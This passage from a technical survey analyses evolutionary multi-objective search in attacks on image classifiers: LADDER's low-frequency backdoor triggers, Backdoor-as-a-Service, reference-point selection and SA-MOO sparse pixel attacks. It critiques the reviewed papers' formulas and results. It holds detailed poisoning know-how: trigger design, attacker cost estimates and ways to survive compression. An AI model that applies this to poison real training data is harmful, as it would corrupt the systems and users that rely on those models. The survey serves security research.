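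LADDER, which an overlapping team presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, keeps the low-frequency region and the surrogate but drops the sum. Liu and colleagues write a trigger as a list of magnitudes $\delta$ and a list of frequency bands $\nu$. To poison an image, they transform each colour channel, change the chosen bands by the listed magnitudes, transform back, and replace the label with the target class. (Both papers print the inverse transform with the pixel and frequency indices swapped, which wouldn't return the original image.)

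With three bands per channel, a colour trigger has nine magnitudes and nine positions, or 27 numbers if each position counts as a row and a column. This is far fewer than the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the search space has to be small because each evaluation takes so much computation. The changes are also very faint. Adding 0.2 to one band of a 32 × 32 channel changes no pixel by more than $0.2 \times 2/32 = 0.0125$, or about three of the 255 brightness levels.

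The search minimises three objectives:

$$O_1=\text{surrogate loss},\qquad O_2=\|\delta\|_2,\qquad O_3=\Big\|\sum_i \text{loc}(\nu_i)\Big\|_2 ,$$

where $\text{loc}(\nu_i)$ is the position of a band relative to the zero-frequency corner. $O_1$ stands for success, $O_2$ for invisibility and $O_3$ for surviving image processing. Nothing in the search actually blurs or compresses an image. Liu and colleagues rely on the general rule that coarse waves survive better.

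Here is how one new trigger might arise, with invented numbers and three bands in all:

| Trigger | Changes and their bands | $O_2$ | $O_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | +0.20 at (1, 2), −0.10 at (0, 3), +0.15 at (2, 0) | 0.27 | 5.8 |
| Parent 2 | −0.30 at (4, 1), +0.05 at (2, 2), +0.10 at (1, 1) | 0.32 | 8.1 |
| Child after crossover | +0.20 at (1, 2), +0.05 at (2, 2), +0.15 at (2, 0) | 0.25 | 6.4 |
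| Child after mutation | +0.24 at (1, 2), +0.05 at (2, 2), +0.15 at (2, 1) | 0.29 | 7.1 |

Crossover takes the middle entry from Parent 2 and the rest from Parent 1. Mutation then strengthens one change and shifts one band. If a child breaks the cap on magnitudes or leaves the low-frequency region, the algorithm varies it again until it complies. (This follows the description in the paper. The operator that Liu and colleagues name, simulated binary crossover, usually creates values near those of the parents instead of swapping entries.)

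Computing $O_2$ and $O_3$ requires no training and doesn't depend on any network. $O_3$ adds the positions before measuring the length, so two bands at (3, 0) and (0, 3) score 4.2, while two bands at (2, 2), one in the red channel and one in the green, score 5.7 even though each is closer to the corner. $O_3$ still favours low frequencies in general, but it can rank individual triggers differently than their average distance from the corner would.

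### Scoring a trigger by training on it

Only $O_1$ is expensive. With the default settings, the search runs as follows:

1. Draw 10 random triggers within the limits and score them.
2. Create 10 new triggers by crossover and mutation.
3. Score each new trigger by fine-tuning the surrogate for 20 epochs on data poisoned with it, then reset the surrogate to its clean weights.
4. Keep 10 of the 20 triggers, using non-dominated sorting and then closeness to objective values that the attacker prefers.
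5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 generations, then poison 5% of the dataset with the trigger whose scores are closest to the best value on each objective.

Resetting the surrogate in step 3 keeps the comparison between triggers fair. Otherwise, the second trigger would start from a surrogate that had already learned to link the first trigger to the target class. Some of that learning could carry over to a similar trigger, making later candidates look better than earlier ones.

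As printed, the formula and the pseudocode define $O_1$ differently. In the formula, the loss covers both clean and poisoned images, which Liu and colleagues say protects benign accuracy as well as attack success. In the pseudocode, the surrogate is trained on the poisoned set and the loss is summed over that set alone. If that set contains only poisoned images, as its definition states, this would be a serious flaw. These images all have the same label, so the surrogate could reach a low loss by predicting that label for every image, whatever the trigger looks like. The two definitions match if the pseudocode uses the same symbol for the whole dataset after poisoning, including the clean images. That reading fits the formula and the results better, because otherwise the search would have had trouble distinguishing a strong trigger from a useless one.

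The reported time for the 210 evaluations is short. For CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 surrogate, Liu and colleagues give 421 seconds for "trigger optimization" in one table and 370 seconds in an appendix. At 421 seconds, each trigger takes about two seconds, and each of the 4,200 epochs takes about a tenth of a second. One pass through all 50,000 training images would normally take several seconds on a graphics card like theirs (an RTX 4090), so each fine-tuning must use only a small part of the data.

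Neither figure is said to include the time needed to train the clean surrogate. Their standard recipe trains for 200 epochs, presumably on the full training set, which could easily take longer than the search. An attacker should expect to need considerably more than seven minutes unless they can download a suitable pre-trained network.

### Success and accuracy on five datasets

In the main tests, the surrogate always had a different architecture from the victim. The surrogates were VGG networks of various depths, and the victims were ResNets or, for SVHN, a small convolutional network.

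| Dataset | ASR | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, poisoned training | $l_2$ norm of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.77% | 92.81% | 92.19% | 0.28 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.93% | 98.55% | 98.37% | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 99.99% | 93.14% | 92.82% | 0.32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 99.54% | 54.60% | 54.20% | 0.61 |
| CelebA (face attributes) | 99.90% | 79.20% | 79.57% | 0.41 |

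The average loss of benign accuracy is 0.23 percentage points. This slightly understates the typical loss because the average includes the CelebA model, which gained 0.37 points. The other four models lost 0.38 points on average. Poisoning has no obvious way of improving a face classifier, so the gain is probably chance variation between training runs, and losses of a few tenths of a point may be mostly chance too. A victim wouldn't notice losses this small, whatever their cause.

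Liu and colleagues compared LADDER with eight other attacks, including BadNets and FTrojan. All eight had attack success rates of at least 92.14% on every dataset, so LADDER doesn't stand out on that measure. Its advantage is that it changes the image less. On CIFAR-10 its trigger has an $l_2$ norm of 0.32, against 0.49 for FTrojan and 2.74 for BadNets. Spread over all 3,072 colour values, LADDER's 0.32 is a typical change of about 1.5 brightness levels. LADDER had the smallest norm on every dataset except SVHN, where WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, had 0.20 against LADDER's 0.28.

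LFBA isn't among the eight, although it is the most closely related method. On the four datasets both papers use, LADDER's trigger is only slightly fainter than LFBA's. On CIFAR-10, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image fidelity in decibels, was 44.81 for LADDER and 44.31 for LFBA, which means the norm of LADDER's trigger was about 6% smaller. The gap was widest on CelebA, where the ratios were 48.57 and 46.27 and the norm was about 23% smaller.

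### After blurring and compression

Liu and colleagues processed the CIFAR-10 test images in eight ways before giving them to the poisoned network, and LADDER's ASR averaged 90.23%. Here are five of the eight, with LFBA's results from its own paper:

| Processing | Benign accuracy with LADDER | LADDER, ASR | LFBA, ASR | BadNets, ASR | FTrojan, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, 3 × 3 | 66.41% | 95.17% | 98.52% | 15.11% | 6.47% |
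| Gaussian blur, 5 × 5 | 61.21% | 94.33% | 97.27% | 6.88% | 3.25% |
| Brightness × 1.5 | 77.15% | 83.32% | not tested | 91.76% | 75.52% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 91.72% | 89.86% | 89.75% | 97.85% | 9.36% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 76.09% | 79.79% | 75.93% | 92.59% | 8.58% |

The blur results are the most impressive, but a victim is unlikely to blur images this heavily, since even the milder blur lowers accuracy by more than 26 points. JPEG compression at quality 90 lowers it by about one point and is routinely applied to photographs. Under that compression, BadNets' crude patch did better than LADDER, because a large, strong pattern can be degraded further before the network stops recognising it.

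Across the six processing operations that both papers tested, LFBA's trigger worked 92.6% of the time on average and LADDER's 91.1%. LFBA did better after blurring and LADDER after strong compression. Adding a separate robustness objective ($O_3$) therefore brought no clear gain over confining the trigger to low frequencies. When LADDER searched the full spectrum with the same settings, its trigger worked only 6.9% of the time after processing. If $O_3$ was still active in that version, it was not enough to move the trigger into the low frequencies.

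Liu and colleagues report that LADDER beat the average competitor by 50.09 percentage points, but three of the eight competitors are versions of LADDER that search the wrong part of the spectrum. The averages are also calculated inconsistently. Those for FTrojan and these three versions include the success rate on *unprocessed* images, which inflates them. Across the eight processing operations alone, the five published attacks had an average success rate of about 52%, so LADDER leads them by roughly 38 points. It leads the best of them, BadNets, by 17.

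### Does the trigger carry over to another network?

The attacker chooses a surrogate without knowing what the victim will train, so a trigger that only worked on one architecture would be nearly useless. Liu and colleagues tested whether triggers transfer between VGG16, ResNet18, GoogLeNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They ran a search with each architecture as the surrogate, planted the resulting trigger in training data for each of the others, and trained the victims for 50 epochs. The attack success rate stayed high for every mismatched pair, and benign accuracy didn't suffer. For ResNet18 and GoogLeNet, using the same architecture for surrogate and victim wasn't the best option.

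Adversarial examples usually transfer less reliably than triggers, because they depend on two networks having made the same mistakes. A trigger only has to be learnable, and if one network can learn a regular pattern from 5% of its training images, another probably can too. Two of LADDER's three objectives also don't involve a network. However, all the victims in the test trained on the attacker's dataset at the same poisoning rate, so the test doesn't cover a victim who lowers that rate by mixing in clean images from elsewhere.

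### A "backdoor" without poisoned data

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) describes Backdoor-as-a-Service, a very different attack that is also called a "backdoor" but needs no poisoned training data and leaves the victim's weights unchanged. It exploits the fact that a classifier often learns more than its task requires. For instance, a filter for sexual images may respond slightly differently to faces from different demographic groups. The attack searches for a way to amplify such a bias until the filter's output reveals which group a face belongs to.

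Each candidate is a tree that describes an image transformation. The tree divides the image into regions, and its leaves specify changes to each region's brightness, colour, frequencies or geometry. The genetic search submits transformed images to the victim model and favours trees for which the two groups get clearly different outputs. Mutation concentrates on the regions that most influence the classifier, and the best trees always survive to the next generation. The fitness function uses the probability margin and the penalty on perturbation size from POBA-GA.

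The finished attack is a wrapper around the victim model. In an invented example, a digit classifier labels most transformed pictures of the letter A as "4" and most other letters as something else. The wrapper transforms each picture, submits it to the classifier, and outputs "A" whenever the answer is 4. Cerreta and Costa report that they turned a classifier for MNIST digits into one that separates letters, and FalconsAI, a filter for sexual images in commercial use, into a classifier of demographic groups.

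This isn't a backdoor by the definition that applies to LADDER, because nobody has planted anything. Testing a candidate requires queries rather than a training run, as it does for an adversarial example. It most closely resembles adversarial reprogramming, in which adding a single perturbation to every input makes an ImageNet model classify handwritten digits.

A LADDER trigger makes the victim's network misclassify inputs in the task it was trained for. Backdoor-as-a-Service instead lets the attacker use the network for a task the victim never intended, but only one that the network's existing biases happen to support. The search needs labeled examples from both groups, and someone who has those could often train a small classifier instead. Cerreta and Costa see the benefit in using the victim's computing resources for free and leaving the victim responsible for what the classifier does.

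## How is the search steered toward the trade-offs an attacker wants?

An attacker submits one image or plants one trigger, so most of a Pareto front is useless to them, but an ordinary multi-objective search covers all of it. When NSGA-II had to choose three of the six example attacks, it dropped B, which had probably fooled the network, and kept D and F, which had not. An attacker who knows roughly which trade-offs they want can build that preference into the search.

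### Before, during or after the search

*Does Preference Always Help?* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2019) classifies methods by when someone states the preference. An attacker who waits until the search is over runs an ordinary multi-objective algorithm and picks a solution from the front it returns. Wang and colleagues did this with LMOA, choosing the successful attack with the smallest $l_1$ norm. The attacker sees which trade-offs are achievable before choosing, but must use queries or training runs to find the whole front.

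One common choice is a knee point, where a small further improvement in one objective makes another much worse. Among the six attacks, moving from D to B lowers the loss by 0.35 and raises the norm by 0.35, while moving from B to A lowers the loss by only 0.15 and raises the norm by 0.50. Beyond B, each unit of loss reduction adds more than three times as much to the norm, so B is the closest point to a knee on this front.

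An attacker who states a preference before the search can use every evaluation on the useful part of the front, but has to guess where that part is. A compromise is to adjust the preference after seeing intermediate results. Li and colleagues tested this with portfolios of shares in 58 Chinese companies. Their simulated investor first asked for far too much, and the algorithms that used this preference did no better than those that did not use it. After the investor revised the request, two of the three preference-based algorithms found portfolios close to it. The quality scores also jumped, but partly because they depend on the request. A backdoor attacker could make such revisions fairly easily, since the whole search runs on their own machine. An attacker with a query limit would use up some queries on each wrong guess.

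### Reference points and regions of interest

The usual way to state a preference in advance is a reference point $z$, which lists the value the attacker would like to reach on each objective. The part of the front that suits the attacker is the region of interest. Tanabe and Li (2023), in *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*, found that researchers had been using three definitions of it, mostly without saying so:

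- the Pareto-optimal points within a chosen radius of the one nearest to $z$
- the points within a chosen radius of the one with the lowest achievement value
- the points that dominate $z$ or, if $z$ is too ambitious for that, the points that $z$ dominates

The achievement value is

$$s(p)=\max_i\ w_i\,(p_i-z_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the solution's value on objective $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. It looks like the Tchebycheff form in MOEA/D, but it has no absolute value. An attack that beats the reference point on every objective therefore gets a negative score, which falls further as the attack improves on all of them. A version with a small added sum also separates attacks that tie on their worst objective.

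R-NSGA-II is a version of NSGA-II that uses a reference point. When a front is too large to survive whole, it fills the remaining places from that front by distance to the reference point instead of crowding distance:

$$d(p)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\left(\frac{p_i-z_i}{p_i^{\max}-p_i^{\min}}\right)^2}.$$

The denominator is the range of each objective in the current population, so the units don't matter. Selecting for closeness tends to crowd the survivors together. R-NSGA-II counters this by randomly removing one of any two candidates that are closer than a set distance.

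Suppose the attacker asks for a loss of 0.20 and a norm of 0.60. With equal weights, the six attacks score as follows:

| Attack | Front | Plain distance | R-NSGA-II distance | Achievement value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.10, 1.20) | 1 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.300 |
| B (0.25, 0.70) | 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.050 |
| C (0.30, 0.90) | 2 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.150 |
| D (0.60, 0.35) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.200 |
| E (0.65, 0.80) | 2 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.225 |
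| F (0.95, 0.05) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.375 |

With three places to fill, R-NSGA-II keeps B, D and A. It drops F, the nearly unaltered image that NSGA-II always keeps because it is at the end of the front. All three definitions of the region of interest also select B, because it is the attack nearest the reference point, has the lowest achievement value, and is the only one on the first front that the reference point dominates.

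### When a reference point helps and when it harms

The definitions based on distance and achievement value pick different points when the attacker asks for too much. Tanabe and Li show this on a quarter-circle front that runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and bulges away from the origin. With a reference point of (0.1, 0.1), the nearest point is the middle of the front. With (−0.1, −0.1), the middle is the farthest point, at a distance of 1.14, and the two ends are the nearest, at 1.10. R-NSGA-II then goes to the ends, although the attacker asked for a balance. The achievement value still picks the middle, where it is lower (0.40, against 0.55 at the ends).

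An attacker who asks for zero loss and zero norm, rather than negative values, also makes this mistake if the best achievable values of both are a little above zero and the front bulges in the same way.

The third definition fails differently, because its region is empty if the reference point lies exactly on the front and grows as the point moves away. If the reference point beats the best value of every objective, it dominates the whole front, so the preference excludes nothing.

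Li and colleagues compared six preference-based algorithms with three ordinary ones on standard test problems with two to ten objectives, running each algorithm 31 times per case. With two objectives, the ordinary algorithms often covered the region of interest as well as the preference-based ones. They fell behind as the number of objectives rose, because a population of fixed size is spread more thinly over a larger front. The preference-based algorithms had a greater advantage in getting a single solution close to the reference point than in covering the region around it, and an attacker usually needs only one solution.

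How the algorithm used the preference mattered as much as having one. The three best were R-NSGA-II; PBEA, which builds the achievement value into its comparisons; and MOEA/D-NUMS, which shifts MOEA/D's weights toward the reference point. Two others, g-NSGA-II and R-MEAD2, did worse than the ordinary algorithms in most cases. g-NSGA-II favours solutions that dominate the reference point or are dominated by it. R-MEAD2 keeps redrawing its weights around the current best solution, so the search is easily misdirected when that solution moves about.

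Given this evidence, a reference point is a reasonable choice for LADDER. It has three objectives and keeps only ten triggers, so spreading them over the whole surface of trade-offs would leave large gaps.

### LADDER's selection rule

Liu and colleagues use rNDSort to select 10 of 20 triggers in each generation. It first keeps any whole fronts that fit, then fills the remaining places with the triggers closest to the attacker's preferred values.

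This resembles R-NSGA-II, but the printed pseudocode calculates the distance for all the remaining triggers, not only for those on the next front. In the six-attack example, the first front has four members and only three places are free, so no front enters whole. The printed rule ranks all six attacks by the plain distance in the table and keeps B, C and D. A rule restricted to the first front would replace C, which is worse than B on both objectives, with A, the attack with the lowest loss.

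The same thing happens in LADDER whenever more than ten of the 20 triggers are on the first front. The printed rule then keeps the ten triggers nearest the reference point, and dominance has no influence. If the objectives were independent, about seven of 20 random triggers would be non-dominated. That number probably rises as the search removes the worst triggers, so this case may well be common in later generations. The fix is simple, and the code may already include it.

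Scoring triggers by their distance from the reference point also penalizes those that do better than it. The preferred norm is 0.4, and LADDER's finished trigger for CIFAR-10 has a norm of 0.32. All else being equal, a trigger with a norm of 0.48 would have scored the same.

The effect can even rank a dominated attack above one that dominates it. If the attacker in the six-attack example had asked for only (0.35, 0.95), both B and C would have met the request, but C would be nearer to the requested point, at a distance of 0.07 against 0.27 for B. The achievement value ranks B first, with −0.05 against −0.025 for C. Tanabe and Li found the same flaw in a quality measure that averages the distances to a reference point. When that point is achievable, the measure can favour dominated solutions over Pareto-optimal ones.

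Restricting the rule to one front would keep C from competing with B. It wouldn't stop a trigger that meets every request with room to spare from losing its place to one that narrowly misses some of them. (The text of the paper speaks of the distance to a preferred *region*, inside which all triggers could tie at zero. The pseudocode and the settings give a single value per objective, which makes it a point.)

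Liu and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with a VGG11 surrogate by plotting the triggers after 1, 10 and 50 generations. After 50 generations, most of the triggers from rNDSort were in the preferred region, while those from ordinary non-dominated sorting were more spread out and included some impractical ones. This would be expected, since the rule selects for closeness. The plots don't show that the trigger the attacker finally plants works any better on a victim, and the default search stops after 20 generations rather than 50.

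### Objectives on different scales

LADDER's preferred values are 0.9 for the surrogate's loss, 0.4 for the norm, and 8 for the band distance $O_3$ (12 for images of 64 × 64 pixels). The printed rule puts the raw numbers into a Euclidean distance without dividing by their ranges. Here are two invented triggers with equal losses:

| Trigger | Norm | Sum of band positions | Band distance | Plain distance to (0.4, 8) |
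|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 0.30 | (7, 6) | 9.22 | 1.22 |
| Strong | 1.20 | (6, 6) | 8.49 | 0.94 |

The rule ranks the strong trigger ahead of the faint one, even though its norm is four times as large, because one of its bands is one place closer to the corner. If the norms in the population spanned a range of 1.2 and the band distances a range of 12, dividing each value by its range would reverse the order, giving 0.13 for the faint trigger and 0.67 for the strong one.

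The value of 0.9 for the loss is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues define the objective as a loss, which the search minimises, but in a figure that illustrates the preference they treat 0.9 as a success rate. These readings lead to quite different searches:

- As a success rate, 0.9 is a sensible request, and a trigger that works 99% of the time is only 0.09 away from it.
- As an average loss, 0.9 is undemanding, since it corresponds to giving the right label a probability of about 0.41. A trigger with an almost perfect loss of 0.01 would be penalised for being 0.89 away.
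- As a loss summed over thousands of images, which is what the formula says, 0.9 is nearly unreachable, and differences in loss could easily outweigh the other two objectives together.

The published triggers still work very well. The cap on magnitudes and the low-frequency limit exclude most bad triggers before selection begins. The reference point also plays no part in the final choice of trigger.

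Differences in scale between objectives have also caused problems outside LADDER. Mogami and Tanabe (2026), in *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest*, show that researchers disagree on whether to define the region of interest before or after rescaling the objectives. Their example is a straight front from (0, 5) to (0.5, 0), with a reference point of (0.4, 6). In the original units, the nearest point on the front is the end at (0, 5). After dividing each objective by its range on the front, the nearest point is (0.15, 3.5). An attacker who wanted one of these points but used an algorithm built to find the other would wrongly conclude that the algorithm had failed. The definition based on dominance avoids this problem because rescaling doesn't change which of two values is lower.

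Rescaling can also distort the search, because the algorithm has to estimate the range of the front from the current population. Mogami and Tanabe summarise an earlier study which found that preference-based algorithms estimate this range much less accurately than ordinary ones, because they don't search for the ends of the front. Suppose the population has converged near the reference point and all its norms lie between 0.30 and 0.34. The algorithm then treats a difference of 0.04 as the full range, so a tiny change in norm can outweigh a substantial change in another objective. In Mogami and Tanabe's own tests with R-NSGA-II, regions defined after rescaling were much harder to approximate than regions defined in the original units, even on problems whose objectives already had the same scale.

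LADDER could avoid this for two of its objectives, the norm and the band distance, by dividing each by a fixed limit that follows from the rules for triggers. For example, with LFBA's cap of 0.5 per band, the norm of nine magnitudes can't exceed 1.5. LADDER would need an estimate only for the loss.

### Success first, then size

Williams and Li (2023) changed the definition of dominance. Their attack, SA-MOO, alters a few pixels of an image and requires the victim's scores. It adds −1, 0 or 1 to each colour channel of a chosen pixel. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so after clipping, the channel becomes fully dark, stays the same or becomes fully bright.

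They begin with three objectives, the loss, the $l_2$ norm and the number of changed pixels, and then drop the pixel count. Because the perturbation's values are −1, 0 and 1, its squared $l_2$ norm equals the number of changed colour values. That number can differ from the number of changed pixels, since changing all three channels of one pixel gives the same norm as changing one channel in each of three pixels.

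The attack starts with two random candidates, each with up to 24 changed pixels for CIFAR-10 or 150 for ImageNet. About 30% of their colour values are 0. Each round then works as follows:

1. Crossover replaces up to a tenth of each candidate's pixels with pixels that only the other candidate has, along with their colours.
2. Mutation replaces a larger share with new random positions and colours. The setting is 20% for targeted attacks and 40% for untargeted ones.
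3. The attacker queries the victim with both children.
4. The better two of the four candidates survive.

Williams and Li report that removing crossover makes no difference to performance. Two candidates soon become nearly identical and have little left to exchange, so almost all progress comes from mutation. Shrinking the mutations as the queries run out gave high success rates more reliably than keeping their size fixed.

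In step 4, one candidate dominates another if any of the following is true:

- It fools the network and the other doesn't.
- Both fool the network, and it has the smaller $l_2$ norm.
- Neither fools the network, and it has the lower loss.

Two candidates either both succeed, both fail, or differ in success, and each case has its own rule. One of the two therefore always dominates the other, unless their norms or losses are exactly equal. Ordinary dominance leaves many pairs undecided, and those pairs are what makes up a front. Here there are none apart from ties, so each "front" from the non-dominated sorting contains a single candidate. The result is a ranking, and the attacker could get the same one from a single number to minimise:

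$$\text{fitness}(\delta)=\begin{cases}\|\delta\|_2 & \text{if }\delta\text{ fools the network}\\ K+L(\delta) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$K$ is any number larger than the largest possible norm, and $L$ is the loss, which is never negative for a failed attack under either loss function. SparseEvo uses almost the same rule, but replaces $K+L$ with infinity because it has access only to labels.

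If A, B and C fool the network in the six-attack example and the others don't, the ranking is B, C, A, D, E, F, and all three successful attacks survive when there are three places. The paper's conclusion describes a search for "a set of trade-off alternatives", but this rule can't keep such a set because it ranks successful attacks by size alone. This doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants the smallest successful change.

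Williams and Li attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per network, with budgets of 1,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet. Every attack used its whole budget, so the search could go on shrinking the change after its first success. They compared SA-MOO with a version that uses ordinary dominance and with an adapted form of Sparse-RS, a random search that keeps one candidate. The adapted form uses the new ranking too. Each cell gives the ASR and the average number of changed pixels:

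| Victim and type of attack | SA-MOO | Ordinary dominance | Adapted Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hardened, untargeted | 84.4%, 15.0 | 82.5%, 19.6 | 83.5%, 21.1 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened, targeted | 44.2%, 18.4 | 8.6%, 23.5 | 44.2%, 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard, untargeted | 91.5%, 18.9 | 87.3%, 20.2 | 90.1%, 20.3 |
| CIFAR-10, standard, targeted | 86.5%, 19.0 | 9.0%, 19.4 | 84.4%, 21.9 |
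| ImageNet, MobileNet, untargeted | 98.2%, 113 | 98.2%, 134 | 97.7%, 135 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50, untargeted | 97.6%, 131 | 86.3%, 134 | 96.9%, 134 |

A hardened network is one trained on adversarial examples. Some labels in the captions for the CIFAR-10 results seem to be swapped, so the rows here follow the text. Three white-box attacks did worse under the same limits, with 35% to 65% untargeted success on the standard CIFAR-10 network, although they are designed to use many more queries.

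SA-MOO and the adapted Sparse-RS have almost the same success rates, so the attack's success doesn't depend on the second candidate or the crossover. SA-MOO's advantage is that it changes fewer pixels, about 29% fewer in the first row but less than 3% fewer on ResNet50. Its reported $l_2$ norms are also smaller, but they can't be ordinary Euclidean norms. Changing 24 pixels alters at most 72 colour values by at most 1 each, so the norm can't exceed about 8.5, yet some of the reported CIFAR-10 averages are above 20. Squared norms would fit the numbers. The norms can still be roughly compared within the paper, but not with those of other attacks.

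Ordinary dominance fails badly on targeted attacks, probably because it lets the search discard the candidates closest to success. Suppose four candidates have (loss, norm) values of (2.0, 6.0), (1.5, 6.5), (2.6, 5.5) and (3.1, 5.0). None dominates another, so the search may keep the last two and discard the second, which has the lowest loss. An untargeted attack often succeeds before this does much damage, but a targeted one needs a long series of improvements in loss.

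With only two places, though, ordinary dominance could not keep a spread of trade-offs. Wang and colleagues' untargeted attacks worked well with it, but they used a larger population and more queries. The comparison shows that ordinary dominance is a poor choice for a tiny population and a small budget, which is a narrower finding than the gap between 9.0% and 86.5% suggests.

### Choosing the order within a front

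*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) leaves dominance as it is and changes only how the search handles candidates within the same front. Each candidate is a list of 4,096 numbers that a pre-trained generator turns into an image. For an attack, one objective is to keep the image close to a reference image, and the other is to change the response of a chosen unit in the network as much as possible. The search can also run in reverse, looking for images that differ as much as possible from the reference while the unit's response stays the same.

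Only the best 15 candidates shape the next round, so if the first front has more than 15, the order within it decides which 15 are used. That order can be random or based on closeness to a reference activation, which is the unit's response to the reference image.

Ordering candidates by closeness suits the reversed search, where the response should stay the same. In an attack, this ordering would favour candidates that barely affect the unit, so random order makes more sense, although it does not favour any particular trade-off along the Pareto front.

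In tests on 77 output units of a hardened ResNet50, the attacks lowered the unit's response by 111% on average, to below zero. The images were an average $l_2$ distance of 72 from the reference image, a change large enough to alter what the picture seemed to show instead of adding faint noise. The researchers attribute this large change partly to the hardened network and partly to their goal of silencing the unit, which is stricter than causing a wrong label. An attacker who needed only a wrong label could stop much earlier, but would have to specify that preference separately, since neither objective measures when the label changes.

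## What do the trade-off fronts show about attacks and models?

An attacker picks one attack from a front, but a researcher can use the whole front to estimate how hard a model is to fool and which of the attack's goals conflict.

### Slope, knee, gaps and movement

The slope of a front measures how much one goal worsens for each unit of improvement in another. Among the six example attacks, B is the knee because beyond it, the same cut in the loss worsens the other goal much more.

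The knee depends on how the attacker writes the objective, though. In that example, the attacker minimises the probability of the correct class. If the attacker minimises the logarithm of that probability instead, the same four attacks stay on the front, but the other objective rises by 0.65 per unit reduction in log-probability from F to D, 0.40 from D to B and 0.55 from B to A, so B is a much weaker knee. An attacker who stops at a knee may therefore be doing so because of the choice of loss function rather than a property of the network.

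A gap in a front can mean that no attack exists there, that the search missed it, or that the selection rule discarded it. NSGA-II created such a gap when it dropped B and kept A, D and F. Suzuki and colleagues report that adding the unaltered image to the starting population made the trade-off between confidence and perturbation size clear on their ImageNet photographs. Even that image had a small error, because converting it to wave patterns and back changed it slightly. An attacker can check a gap by rerunning the search with a constraint that forces it into the empty range.

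Hardening a model should move the front away from the origin, so that a perturbation of a given size does less damage. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, plotted fronts for one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network's confidence collapsed after a minimal perturbation, while three hardened networks kept theirs over a small range of perturbation sizes.

The front of a single image reaches a margin of zero at the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. A robustness curve, which *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed, counts how many images have reached that point at each size. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give three points on such curves for five CIFAR-10 networks. The figures are the share of test images that each network got wrong under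 a gradient attack within the $l_\infty$ limit:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin penalty and adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin penalty for two norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training gives the best network at a perturbation size of 1/255 but the worst of the four hardened networks at 8/255, so the curves cross. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, Risse and colleagues also found a bend in the curve near 0.1, the perturbation size used in training. They suggest that the networks may have overfitted to that size, with decision boundaries just beyond it.

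Rankings of newer defences are also unstable. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the perturbation size in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places under the $l_2$ norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under $l_\infty$. Hardening a model may even move two fronts in opposite directions. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes, but does not measure, a model that becomes more robust to $l_\infty$ attacks but slightly less robust to blur or colour shifts.

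Defenders also search for trade-off fronts, in which each point is a network instead of an attack. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a case in which NSGA-II trades off accuracy on clean images, accuracy under attack and model size. The slope of that front measures how much clean accuracy or compactness a defender gives up for robustness.

### LADDER with objectives removed

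Liu and colleagues repeated LADDER's CIFAR-10 search with some of its three objectives missing:

| Objectives kept | ASR | $l_2$ norm | ASR after processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.99% | 0.3183 | 82.52% |
| Success, stealth | 99.99% | 0.4007 | 24.94% |
| Success, robustness | 99.85% | 3.5095 | 93.84% |
| Stealth, robustness | 94.83% | 0.2020 | 64.62% |
| Success | 99.88% | 2.9437 | 11.42% |

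Removing the stealth objective raises the norm elevenfold, from 0.3183 to 3.5095, and increases success after image processing by 11 percentage points. Removing the robustness objective lowers success after processing from 82.52% to 24.94% but doesn't change success on unprocessed images.

Removing the stealth objective can't fully explain the rise in the norm. Under LADDER's default limits, no trigger can have a norm above 1.5. Both variants without the stealth objective are far above that, so they must have run with a looser cap or more frequency bands. With the default limits, the norm would have risen less than fivefold.

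Without the success objective, the search never trains a network, yet its trigger works 94.83% of the time. This search took about 10 seconds, compared with 421 for the full search. Dropping either of the other objectives saved no time, so fine-tuning the surrogate must take nearly all of the 421 seconds.

The search still needs the success objective. Stealth and robustness, as LADDER defines them, don't compete, because the search can shrink the trigger's magnitudes without moving its bands. A trigger with zero magnitude would be ideal for both. The limit of 20 generations and the preferred norm of 0.4 may be all that kept this trigger strong enough to work.

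Small differences in the last column probably mean little. Liu and colleagues report 82.52% for the full attack here but 90.23% in their main test on the same dataset, and they don't explain the gap.

### How well does random noise do?

Liu and colleagues also tested triggers that no search had improved. They generated a 3 × 3 pattern of random noise with an $l_2$ norm of 0.25, made two stronger copies, and planted each version in the low, middle or high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images. The victim was a ResNet18. Each cell gives the ASR before and after image processing:

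| $l_2$ norm | Low frequencies | Middle frequencies | High frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.12%, 81.51% | 99.96%, 30.65% | 100%, 30.62% |
| 0.5 | 95.89%, 91.70% | 100%, 31.50% | 100%, 33.31% |
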